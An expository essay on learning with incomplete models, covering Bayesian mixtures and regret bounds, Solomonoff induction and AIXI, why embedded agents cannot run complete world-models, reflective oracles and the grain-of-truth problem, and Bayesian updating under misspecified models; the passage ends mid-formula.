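# Incomplete models in learning theory: how an agent can use patterns in a world it cannot fully model

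## Learning from a set of hypotheses

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how a learner can use past data to predict or act. The learner usually starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which fully describes how the data might arise. The classical theorems bound how much error the learner makes before it settles on the right hypothesis. An incomplete model is a hypothesis that specifies some features of the data and leaves the rest open. Researchers study such models because they suspect that the real world is usually too complex for any full description of it to be on the learner's list.

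A sequence of bits makes the difference concrete. Number the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, let each odd-numbered bit repeat the bit before it, and put anything at all in the even-numbered positions:

0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 …

Half of this copied-bit sequence is perfectly predictable. The other half may follow no rule that a computer program could carry out. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter listed the sequence among his unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), remarking that any child soon notices the pattern. Vanessa Kosoy used it to introduce her theory of learning with incomplete models in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017).

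It is reasonable to require that, after enough pairs, a learner predicts every odd-numbered bit with near certainty, whatever the even-numbered bits do and without having to work those out first. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* holds that this should be obvious in a general theory of learning agents, not a hard theorem.

The example is less artificial than it looks. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) compares it with learning to recognise handwritten characters from a stream in which each image is followed by its label. A fairly simple rule leads from image to label, but we need not assume that a simple or even computable rule generates the images.

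### Prediction by a weighted mixture

The environment is whatever produces the learner's observations. A forecaster is a rule that turns the observations so far into a probability distribution over future ones. A complete model is a hypothesis that gives, for every finite string x, the probability q(x) that the observations begin with x. Once x has been observed, the model's probability that the next bit is b is q(xb)/q(x).

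One complete model of the copied-bit sequence is "toss a fair coin for each even-numbered bit, then copy the result". It includes the coin only because a complete model must assign probabilities to the even-numbered bits, even if the learner has no idea what determines them.

Since the learner does not know which model is true, it takes a whole set of them, its hypothesis class, and gives each model q a positive weight w(q), with the weights adding up to 1. These weights are its prior. Bayes' rule then revises them. After the observations x, the new weight of q is w(q)·q(x), divided by the sum of that product over all the models, so that models which gave a high probability to what actually happened gain at the expense of the others. The learner's forecast is the average of the models' forecasts under the current weights. This is the same as forecasting with the single distribution

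m(x) = Σ w(q)·q(x),

where the sum runs over all models in the class. Statisticians call m the Bayesian mixture.

For example, a class might contain only two models: a coin model, in which every bit is a fair coin toss, and a copying model, in which only the even-numbered bits are tosses and each is repeated in the next bit. Each successful copy doubles the copying model's weight relative to the coin model, because the copying model gave that bit probability 1 and the coin model gave it 1/2. If the copying model's prior weight is only 1/1024, the two models have about equal weight after ten matching pairs, and the mixture gives the next copy a probability of about 3/4. After twenty pairs, the copying model has roughly a thousand times the coin model's weight, and the probability of the next copy is above 0.999.

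*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) bounds the number of mistakes a small prior weight can cause when every model is deterministic, meaning that it predicts one definite sequence. The learner predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it and discards every model that errs. Whenever the learner is wrong, the models that erred held at least half of the remaining weight, so discarding them at least halves it. The true model never errs, so the total never falls below that model's prior weight w. The learner therefore makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, or 10 if w is 1/1024, however long the sequence runs. A learner that follows only the simplest surviving model can make m − 1 mistakes before it reaches the m-th model on its list, while a vote with suitable weights makes only about 2 log₂ m.

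Models that predict with probabilities are usually scored by log loss, because counting mistakes is too crude. If a forecaster gave probability r to the bit that occurred, its loss is log₂(1/r) bits. The loss is zero when r is 1 and one bit when r is 1/2, and it grows without limit as r approaches zero. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their log losses add, so the mixture's total loss on the string x is log₂(1/m(x)).

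The guarantee now takes two steps, which Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets out. Let p be the true model. The sum that defines m(x) contains the term w(p)·p(x), and none of the other terms is negative, so

m(x) ≥ w(p)·p(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log₂(1/m(x)) − log₂(1/p(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w(p)).

The left side is the mixture's total excess log loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the true model from the start. The right side does not depend on x or its length. If the true model has prior weight 1/1024, the learner's excess loss is therefore at most 10 bits in total. In the two-model class above, if the copying model is true, the excess is about 9 bits after ten pairs and then approaches 10 bits without reaching it.

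Hutter measures the error at each step by taking the difference between the square roots of the mixture's probability and the true probability for each possible next observation, squaring it, and adding up the results. If p generates the data, the expected sum of these errors over all time is at most ln(1/w(p)), which is about 6.9 for a weight of 1/1024. Because this sum is finite, the errors must approach zero. With that weight, the expected number of steps at which the error exceeds 0.1 is at most about 69. The bound doesn't specify when those steps occur, and some may come very late.

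### Merging of opinions

A learner that plans ahead also needs probabilities for distant events. The classical result on this is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains it using two observers who start from different priors and watch the same data forever. The total variation distance is the largest disagreement between their probabilities for any future event, including events that depend on the entire infinite future. If the second observer gives a positive probability to every event to which the first does, this distance shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to the first observer's distribution.

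The true environment p can take the place of the first observer, and the Bayesian mixture m can take the place of the second. The condition holds because, by the inequality from the last derivation, m assigns every event at least w(p) times its probability under p. So once the learner has learned the model, even its long-range forecasts become reliable. In the class of two models, if the copying model is true, the mixture's probability that the copying will continue forever tends to 1, and it exceeds 0.999 after twenty pairs.

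Predictions of the whole future can converge slowly. When the learner forecasts h steps ahead, the bound on its total expected error in Hutter's *Discrete MDL* grows in proportion to h. For the infinite future, *Discrete MDL* proves convergence but gives no bound on the total error. It illustrates why with a class of two sequences, one all 1s and the other n 1s followed by 0s for ever. The first n symbols are the same in both, so the learner cannot tell the sequences apart until it has seen more than n symbols, and n can be arbitrarily large.

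QuantEcon also simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts by giving heads a probability of about 0.11, and the other about 0.89. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but their probabilities for some future event still differ by 0.23.

We cannot simply drop the condition on positive probabilities. If one observer assigns probability 1 to an event, the other assigns it probability 0, and no finite amount of data settles whether it occurs, their largest disagreement can stay at 1 forever.

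### Realizability and regret

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is one of the learner's complete models, and nonrealizable otherwise. The derivation above used realizability only to ensure that the sum m(x) contained a term for the true model p. The same inequality holds for any other model q in the class, on any sequence, so the mixture never does much worse than q. But if the true environment is not in the class, the mixture can do about as well as every model in it and still make forecasts far from the truth.

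This can go badly wrong in a small variation on the running example. Let the even-numbered bits all be 0, so that the whole sequence is 0 0 0 0 …, and start the learner with two equally weighted models. One is the copying model, and the other, its rival, gives probability 1 to a 0 at every even-numbered position and tosses a fair coin at every odd-numbered one. Each model gives probability 1 to one bit of every pair and 1/2 to the other, so their weights are equal again after each complete pair. Within a pair, the even-numbered 0 shifts the weights to two to one in favour of the rival. The mixture therefore gives the copied bit a probability of 1/3·1 + 2/3·1/2 = 2/3 at every odd-numbered position, however long the sequence continues.

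Although the learner has the right pattern in its class, it never comes to rely on that pattern. The log(1/w) bound holds throughout against both models but doesn't prevent this. The learner fails because the copying model's weight also depends on its forecasts for the even-numbered bits, where it uses a coin only as a placeholder. A hypothesis consisting of all the distributions under which the copying holds would need no placeholder.

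Learners are commonly compared with a standard other than the truth. Regret is the amount by which a learner earned less than the standard would have or, when the score is a loss, the amount by which the learner's loss was greater. The mixture's regret against any model q in its class is at most log₂(1/w(q)), whether or not the problem is realizable. Kosoy points out that the guarantees available in the nonrealizable setting usually cover only short-term forecasts, so the learner loses the long-range reliability that merging of opinions gave it.

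A learner that acts is usually judged against the best available policy, where a policy is a rule that chooses an action after each history of actions and observations. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines the expected regret of a policy in an environment as its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any policy could achieve there. A good learner would have low regret in every environment of its class, but some classes make that impossible. The essay describes two environments in which the first action leads irrevocably to heaven or to hell, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. Whatever the agent does first, its regret is high in one of them, and it can't find out which environment it is in until after it has acted.

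### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

One way to reduce the risk of nonrealizability is to enlarge the set of hypotheses. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, takes this to the limit by using a Bayesian mixture over every computable probability distribution on sequences. The class is actually slightly larger, because it also admits programs that may stop producing output. The prior weight of a model is 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on some fixed universal computer. Simple environments therefore get large weights. By the log(1/w) bound, if a 100-bit program specifies the environment, the mixture's total excess log loss is at most 100 bits. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, or the mixture itself, so Solomonoff induction is an ideal that practical methods can only approximate.

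Hutter argues that the class is large enough for any practical purpose, because a physical system outside it would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to imply that physical processes are computable. But the copied-bit sequence can fall outside the class, since its even-numbered bits need not be computable, and then the bound against the true environment does not apply. The open problem on Hutter's list was whether Solomonoff induction still predicts the copies. Lattimore and colleagues found that a normalised version does, while the unnormalised version can fail.

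AIXI is Hutter's extension of the scheme to an agent. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are all the programs that turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of observations and rewards, each with weight 2 to the power of minus its length. The agent keeps the programs that reproduce its history so far and picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon. It calculates that expectation by alternately averaging over what the environment might return and maximising over the actions it could take next, until it reaches the horizon.

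AIXI is also incomputable. A version limited to programs of length at most l and running time at most t still needs computation time on the order of t·2^l. AIXI's guarantees are also weaker than those for pure prediction, and Hutter conceded in 2009 that it still lacked a convincing notion of optimality. Part of the difficulty is that the class of all computable environments includes pairs like the heaven and hell above, so no agent can have low regret in all of them.

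## Why a complete model of the world cannot fit inside the agent

AIXI can have every computable environment in its hypothesis class only because AIXI itself is incomputable. An agent that runs on a real computer is part of the world it tries to model, and the world is larger than the agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such an agent embedded and illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei, who is like AIXI, plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same kind of parts, and her own decision is one of the facts about that environment.

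Whether Emmy can have a complete model of her world depends on what counts as having one. The model's description might not fit in her memory. It might fit, but take too long to compute the probabilities she needs. Or she might compute a forecast in time and then make it false by acting on it. The usual arguments against complete models establish different obstacles, and some establish less than they seem to.

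### Storing a model

An agent can't fit inside its own head, as Demski and Garrabrant put it. If the agent is part of the environment, a fully detailed model of the environment includes a fully detailed model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the whole agent. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, while a world made up of that memory and one more bit has 2^(n+1). Whatever code the agent uses, at least two states of the world must share a state of the memory, so no agent can have a separate record for each state its world might be in.

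A complete model can be much smaller than the world it describes, because it is a rule for assigning probabilities, and a short rule can govern an enormous world. A reader of *Embedded World-Models*, an illustrated blog version of part of the survey, questioned the claim that an embedded agent can never hold an exact model and asked what it assumes. The survey accepts much of this objection, since it allows that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them.

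It may seem that the agent's description of itself, at least, would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. This instruction shows why it need not:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out an exact copy of it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computation, generalises this. For any computation we want a program to perform on its own full text, there is a program that obtains its own text and performs that computation. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use the theorem to build a program that makes queries about itself without simulating itself.

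A learner can store a complete model of a sequence and still be unable to compute everything it predicts. In the copied-bit sequence, suppose that a short program determines the even-numbered bits, that computing bit 2k takes 2^k steps, and that no faster method exists. The learner can easily store this program, but bit 200 takes 2^100 steps, and a computer that carried out a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. The learner therefore can't use the program to predict bit 200, though it can still predict bit 201 by copying bit 200.

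### Running a model

Kosoy's resource argument is about running models. As she told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP, an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, and this makes it too big to fit among them. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The learner runs every model in its class, as a Bayesian mixture does.
2. Running all the models and updating their weights takes more computation than running any one of them.
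3. Computing what the world will do takes at least as much computation as the learner uses, because the learner is part of the world.

The world is therefore not one of the models. For example, the time-limited version of AIXI needs about a million times as much computation as its most computationally demanding model if it considers programs of up to 20 bits.

Kosoy concludes that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The agent gives all its weight to models it can run, so it assigns probability 1 to something false. Bayes' rule can't correct the mistake, because a model that starts with zero weight stays at zero. Averaging doesn't help either, since the average of models the agent can run is another model it can run.

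This belief concerns the process behind the observations, which can still look arbitrarily complicated. The coin model needs very little computation, yet it gives probability 1 to the event that no program could generate the bits, because there are only countably many computable sequences and each has probability zero. A class of models that need little computation leaves out processes that need a lot of it and whose results differ from coin tosses, like the program with 2^k steps. The coin model gives probability zero to the exact sequence which that program produces.

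Demski and Garrabrant dispute a similar criticism of AIXI. The log(1/w) bound doesn't require a computable world, so they interpret AIXI as assuming that all forecasting algorithms are computable, not that the world is. On this view, the hypotheses are experts that the learner trusts to different degrees, without having to believe that any of them is right. But Demski and Garrabrant add that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions still require the true environment to be in the hypothesis class.

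A learner does not always have to run every model, as Kosoy herself noted in an interview with Will Petillo. Her exception was the Markov decision process, an environment in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The number of such environments grows exponentially with the number of states, but there are efficient ways to learn which one is true. With 10 states, 2 actions and no randomness, there are 10^20 possibilities, because each of the 20 pairs of state and action can lead to any of 10 states. The learner only has to fill in a table with 20 entries. However, each of these models takes little compute to run, so the exception gives us no reason to think that the world is among them.

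A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's work, described a learner that can find the true model without being able to run any of its models. An unknown rule assigns a number to every graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The number is the size of either the largest set of points that are all joined to one another or the largest set in which no two are joined. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number for large graphs. But the learner can find out which rule is true by asking for the number assigned to a graph of n points in which every pair is joined. The first rule gives n, and the second gives 1.

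The reply in the discussion was that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This reply is a judgement of plausibility, whereas the original argument looked like a proof. The example weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because the learner still can't forecast the label of a large new graph after it has found the rule. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* says that an agent cannot "specify" a hypothesis more complex than itself, and calls this irreflexivity. The claim holds despite both exceptions if "specify" is replaced with "run".

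The remaining premise, that the world takes at least as much computation as the learner, is the weakest. An agent that computes for a billion steps and then always presses the same button takes a long time to run but is trivial to predict. A complete model also only has to give probabilities for the agent's observations, which may not depend on the agent's inner workings. So the resource argument proves that an agent can't simulate everything in its world, itself included, step by step as fast as the world runs, but it doesn't rule out a faster way to predict the observations.

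An agent that cannot hold a complete model of the world might still hold one that takes little compute and is close enough to the truth. Commenters on *Embedded World-Models* disagreed about what "close" can mean. One pointed out that ideals such as Solomonoff induction involve searching through all practical strategies and following the best, but that this search is not itself a practical strategy. Any agent someone could build is just one of those strategies, so saying that it approximates the ideal is like saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult all possible chess players and weight their moves by past performance".

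Another commenter answered that a complete search of chess is also impossible, yet a search that stops after a few moves and scores the position plays decently. The first commenter replied that many different procedures approach the same ideal in the limit, so the ideal can't explain why some of them work well when cut short and others work badly. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent also faces problems, such as self-reference, that differ in kind from the problem of approximating Bayesian updating. They don't object to studying ideals that nobody could run.

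### Predicting an agent that can use the prediction

Suppose we want to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at our map and then choose a different route to prove it wrong. No map we draw can be right. *Embedded Agency* uses this example to show that a model inside the world can change the world it describes. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy similarly argues that nobody can tell you what you will do, because you might listen and do the opposite.

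The argument behind both examples is a diagonal construction. Suppose that a program P takes the description of any agent that has to choose between 0 and 1, always finishes, and correctly returns the agent's choice. We can then build an agent D that works as follows:

1. D obtains its own description d, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. D runs P on d and gets the prediction P(d).
3. D chooses 1 − P(d).

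Because P always finishes, D makes a choice. If P predicted D correctly, P(d) would equal 1 − P(d), but neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that equation. So no program correctly predicts every agent.

Predicting with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Let P return the probability p that D chooses 1, and let D choose 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. D's choice is then certain, but P gives it a probability of at most 1/2.

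This argument doesn't depend on limits on storage or running time, since D's description can be short and P can be fast. If P takes at most a second, any agent with slightly more than a second to decide has time to run P, and D is one such agent. Any prediction method fast enough for agents to run before they act is therefore wrong about some of those agents, so the shortcut that the resource argument left open can't exist in general.

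The environment can act as D for a learner. For example, the even-numbered bits of the copied-bit sequence could come from a device that runs the learner's own forecasting program and outputs whichever bit the forecast makes less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. The learner gives each of these bits a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit each time and at least 1,000 bits over 1,000 pairs. A correct model of the device would have no loss on these bits. If that model had any positive weight w in the learner's prior, the log(1/w) bound would keep the learner's total excess loss finite. Because the loss grows without limit, the model must have zero weight.

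This holds for every Bayesian learner that a computer can run, however large its class. The environment missing from that class takes only a little more computation than the learner. The odd-numbered bits still repeat the bits before them, and the device doesn't make that pattern harder to learn.

Some agents can still predict themselves despite this construction. An agent that always chooses 0 can store the correct prediction "0" and consult it at any time. A program can also predict D by running P on d and reversing the answer. The contradiction arises only when an agent can obtain a particular prediction before it acts and is disposed to defy it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if an agent without that disposition would fulfil any of several predictions on hearing it, a predictor can control what the agent does by choosing which one to announce.

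### Agents that model one another

Opponents in a game have an ordinary reason to act like a device that copies the learner's program. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match and Bob wins if they differ, so Bob wants to show the side Alice does not expect.

Suppose that Alice decides by running Bob's program to see what he will show, and Bob decides by running Alice's. Let A and B be the times they need. Alice has to complete Bob's computation and then do some work of her own, so A > B. For the same reason, B > A. No finite times satisfy both, so Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, and so on, and neither program finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups holds poison from what his opponent expects him to think.

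This proves that two agents can't both predict each other by full simulation. Either can fully simulate the other if the other uses a simpler method. Kosoy concludes more generally that if our environment contains agents that predict us, we can't predict them. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* explains the reasoning with a powerful predictor called Omega. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because it would include a perfect model of Bob himself. The argument depends on irreflexivity, so it holds for models that Bob has to run, though he could still store Omega's program. Kosoy treats Newcomb's problem as a case of this kind, since it involves a predictor that fills boxes according to what it expects the agent to take.

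Game theorists met the same difficulty. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who repeat a game forever approach an ε-Nash equilibrium if each player chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs, and gives positive prior probability, however small, to the policies the others actually follow. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, every player's expected payoff is within ε of the best they could get against the others' policies. Kalai and Lehrer called the condition on the priors a grain of truth.

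In games, realizability is called a grain of truth, and it is harder to obtain. If the opponent is also a Bayesian, its true policy is a best response to its beliefs about the same class of policies. The class must therefore contain the best responses to priors over itself, and enlarging the class changes those best responses. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class that contains the best responses to its own priors.

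*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in that round by defecting, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The example uses the class of policies that cooperate until some fixed time, which may be infinite, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian who believes that the opponent follows one of these policies will cooperate until the danger of a defection becomes too great and then defect forever, so the Bayesian's own policy is also in the class.

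The class loses the property if we add Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against Tit-for-Tat, an agent can do better by starting to cooperate again after a defection, and no policy in the original class does that. Leike and colleagues say this failure is typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

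### Reflective oracles

Game theory usually resolves such circularity by randomising. If Bob shows each side of his coin with probability 1/2, Alice can forecast that probability exactly but gains nothing from doing so. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano turned this into a general method in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer alone. Ordinarily, no oracle can answer every question about programs that consult that same oracle, so a series of increasingly powerful oracles is needed.

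A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it. Each question (T, x, p) is whether program T, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If T always finishes, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is smaller. When the two are equal, it may answer at random. If T sometimes runs forever, the oracle may assign the probability of that happening to either output.

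This avoids the paradox when T queries the oracle about whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. T outputs 0 on a yes and 1 on a no, so if the oracle returns yes with probability a, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to return yes every time, making 1 − a equal to 0. If 1 − a were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to return no every time, making 1 − a equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be 1/2, and the oracle returns yes or no with equal probability.

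Alice can now ask the oracle about Bob instead of running him, and Bob can ask it about Alice. Each question takes one step, however long the program it concerns would run, so neither has to wait for the other. Leike and colleagues prove that the class of policies that programs can carry out with the oracle contains the best responses that Bayesians need. An agent's hypotheses can then include agents exactly as powerful as itself. Irreflexivity therefore limits agents that have to do their own computing, but it is not logically necessary for every conceivable agent.

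Earlier impossibility results had made such a class look unlikely. John Nachbar showed that in many repeated games no class of policies satisfies all of a certain list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that for every randomising policy, the class contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomising policy would take with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this condition. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does something else. Every deterministic policy in the class eventually takes an action that this policy would never take.

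Wyeth and colleagues also report that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove a fully correct solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own version of the problem, and they supply one. It applies to players who know which game they are in. A Bayesian player who doesn't know can keep following a poor strategy forever, even with a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, both players of matching pennies start out almost certain that they will lose every future reward if they depart from a fixed habit. One repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always shows heads and wins one third. Neither ever tries a different strategy, though either could do better with one. Players who use Thompson sampling do approach an equilibrium. They draw one model at random according to its current weight, follow the best policy for that model for a while, and then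 draw again, which makes them experiment enough to avoid this problem.

The solution works only if all the agents consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a road with no rule about sides, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. One reflective oracle predicts that both will keep left, another predicts that both will keep right, and either is correct if both drivers use it. If each driver uses a different oracle, both predict wrongly and they collide. A shared oracle settles in advance which consistent set of beliefs everyone will hold. Wyeth and colleagues note that separate oracles would have to answer questions about one another consistently.

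No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approach one by trial and error. Their procedure assigns rough answers to the first k questions on a list and runs the programs those questions are about for k steps to check that the answers don't contradict what the programs do. It then moves on to more questions and more precise answers, and backtracks when it finds no consistent way to continue. The answers eventually converge, but an agent using the procedure can never tell how accurate its current answers are.

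Demski and Garrabrant consider this a serious limitation, because agents in the theory need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Later work has kept the assumption. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with their observations, and so treat themselves as part of the world. They say the grain of truth requirement is challenging to meet for non-trivial classes, and they too rely on a reflective oracle to do so.

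## What learners with complete models achieve when none is true

An agent without a reflective oracle usually has to learn from models that are all false. Bayes' rule still shifts weight among these models, but the weight cannot converge on a true one.

### Bayesian updating with false models

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) describes a fair coin and a learner with only two models of it. Heads has probability 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other, and the learner starts with equal weights on both. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore rises or falls by about 0.405 at every toss, with equal probability.

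After n tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √n. After 10,000 tosses the difference is about 100, which puts the log odds about 40 from zero and the odds at about 4 × 10^17 to 1 in favor of one model. The learner is almost certain of that model, although neither is closer to the truth than the other. Yang and Zhu calculate that after 10,000 tosses there is a 9% chance that both models still have more than 1% of the weight. After a million tosses, the chance is 0.9%.

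The certainty doesn't last either, because a random walk like this one returns to zero infinitely often with probability 1. The learner eventually becomes just as certain of the other model, then later switches back. The average time between returns is infinite, so one false model can dominate for a very long time.

Before the first toss, the learner's forecast for heads was the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is exactly right, but updating on the data made it worse. The log(1/w) bound still holds, so the learner's total log loss is at most one bit more than the better model's. But over 10,000 tosses, the better model typically loses about 270 bits more than a forecaster who knows the coin is fair.

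A learner can become confident in the worse of two false models even when the two are not exactly tied. Yang and Zhu replace the 0.4 model with one in which heads has probability 0.42, which is slightly less wrong than 0.6. The learner eventually settles on the 0.42 model, but after 1,000 tosses it still has a 14.8% chance of giving the 0.6 model more than 99% of the weight, and that chance stays above 1% until about 11,600 tosses. This happens only because the two models err in opposite directions. If the choice is between 0.4 and 0.42, the learner settles on 0.42 without such reversals.

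Yang and Zhu suspect that the same effect explains a puzzle in biology, where Bayesian methods often give a single evolutionary tree a probability near 1. The first such calculation gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999. Biologists sometimes get conflicting trees, each with very high probability, when they analyse the same data under different assumptions about how DNA changes.

The usual measure of how far a model q is from the truth p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

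D(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log₂(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations y. This is the average extra log loss per observation of a forecaster who uses q instead of p. For the fair coin it is 0.029 bits for the 0.4 and 0.6 models and 0.019 bits for the 0.42 model.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's weight concentrates on the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him with the first study of the question and gives his result for independent observations from one fixed distribution. The law of large numbers explains why the result holds. The log odds between two models are a sum with one term per observation, and the average term is the difference between the two divergences. The closer model's lead therefore tends to grow in proportion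 to n, the number of observations, while random fluctuations grow only in proportion to √n. With the 0.42 and 0.6 models, the average lead after 1,000 tosses is about 11 bits, but a typical fluctuation is about 17 bits. After 10,000 tosses, the average lead is about 107 bits and a typical fluctuation is about 53 bits.

When two models are equally close, the lead averages zero and only the fluctuations remain. Berk's theorem still holds in the original coin example, but it doesn't help the learner, because the set of closest models contains both 0.4 and 0.6 and the theorem doesn't determine how the weight moves within that set.

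Infinite classes need further conditions. *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response* (2014) gives three that are together sufficient: the model's parameters range over a compact set (such as the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included), the prior gives positive weight to the models near the closest one, and models with nearly the smallest divergence also have nearly the same parameters. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe, and bounds the speed of concentration. Two counterexamples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) show that, for such classes, a prior that covers the neighbourhood of the closest model is not enough to guarantee concentration.

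The assumption of a fixed distribution matters most for a learner in a complicated world. Suppose the learner's models are all the biases of a coin, with a uniform prior, and the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The learner's forecast stays close to the frequency of heads so far, which swings between about 1/3 and 2/3. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the symbol in that run, but the next run contains only the other symbol and is longer than all the previous runs combined. No single bias remains the best fit to the sequence, so the forecast never converges.

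### Bets that always look favourable

A learner that bets on its forecasts can keep losing money without ever expecting to. Suppose that in each round Omega, the predictor from the last section, has two new yes-or-no questions. Bob believes each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and the two answers are independent. Omega asks him one of the questions, and he can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins him $1.10 and a wrong one costs him $1, so he expects to gain 1/2·1.10 − 1/2·1 = $0.05 if he bets.

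But Omega knows the answers and can predict how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both with probability 1/4. Otherwise, Omega picks a question he will get wrong, so his expected payoff is really 1/4·1.10 − 3/4·1 = −$0.475 per round.

Bob won't learn from this to decline if all his models assume that his bet has no influence on the answer to the current question. Whatever probability r he gives to yes, either r or 1 − r is at least 1/2, so he always expects a payoff of at least $0.05 from one of the two bets. If he notices that the answers are usually no, he switches to betting on no, and Omega, who foresees the switch, starts to pick questions whose answer is yes.

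Bob's bet changes which question Omega asks, but his assumption looks harmless because the bet doesn't change the answer to either question. Bob could avoid the problem with a model in which the answer he faces depends on his bet, but this is a strange causal structure to include in advance. He could also bet by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, which would let him win half his bets and make a profit.

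Bob wins a quarter of the rounds, so this is not strictly a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money however things turn out), though some people would call it one. Besides, a bookmaker who knows all the answers could take money from many sensible people. The example is still awkward for Bayesians, because Bob has unlimited data about his own losses and none of his models lets him draw the obvious conclusion.

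### Competing with the best model in the class

A learner can aim to do nearly as well as the best model in its class, which is a less ambitious goal than finding the truth. Learning theorists call this agnostic learning, because it assumes nothing about the true environment. The log(1/w) bound is a guarantee of this kind. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) compares the approach with Solomonoff induction. A learner that follows the advice of a set of experts performs well relative to those experts in any environment, whereas Solomonoff's mixture performs well relative to every predictor, but only on average and in computable environments. Hutter finds assumptions about prediction strategies less of a philosophical compromise than assumptions about the environment.

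How much this achieves on the copied-bit sequence depends on the even-numbered bits. Suppose they are fair coin tosses and the copying model is in the class. No forecaster can average less than one bit of loss on a fair toss, so a learner whose total loss is close to the copying model's must also predict the copies well.

The guarantee is weaker when the even-numbered bits are easier to predict. On the sequence of zeros in the first section, the mixture of the copying model and its rival gives each even-numbered 0 a probability of 3/4 and each copy a probability of 2/3. It loses 0.415 bits on each even-numbered 0 and 0.585 on each copy, for a total of one bit per pair, the same as the copying model. The guarantee limits only the total loss, so the learner's smaller loss on the even-numbered bits offsets its failure on the odd-numbered ones.

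When the learner acts, relying on a false model can cost something at every step, so an agnostic regret bound has an extra term:

regret after T steps ≤ d·T + (a term that grows more slowly than T).

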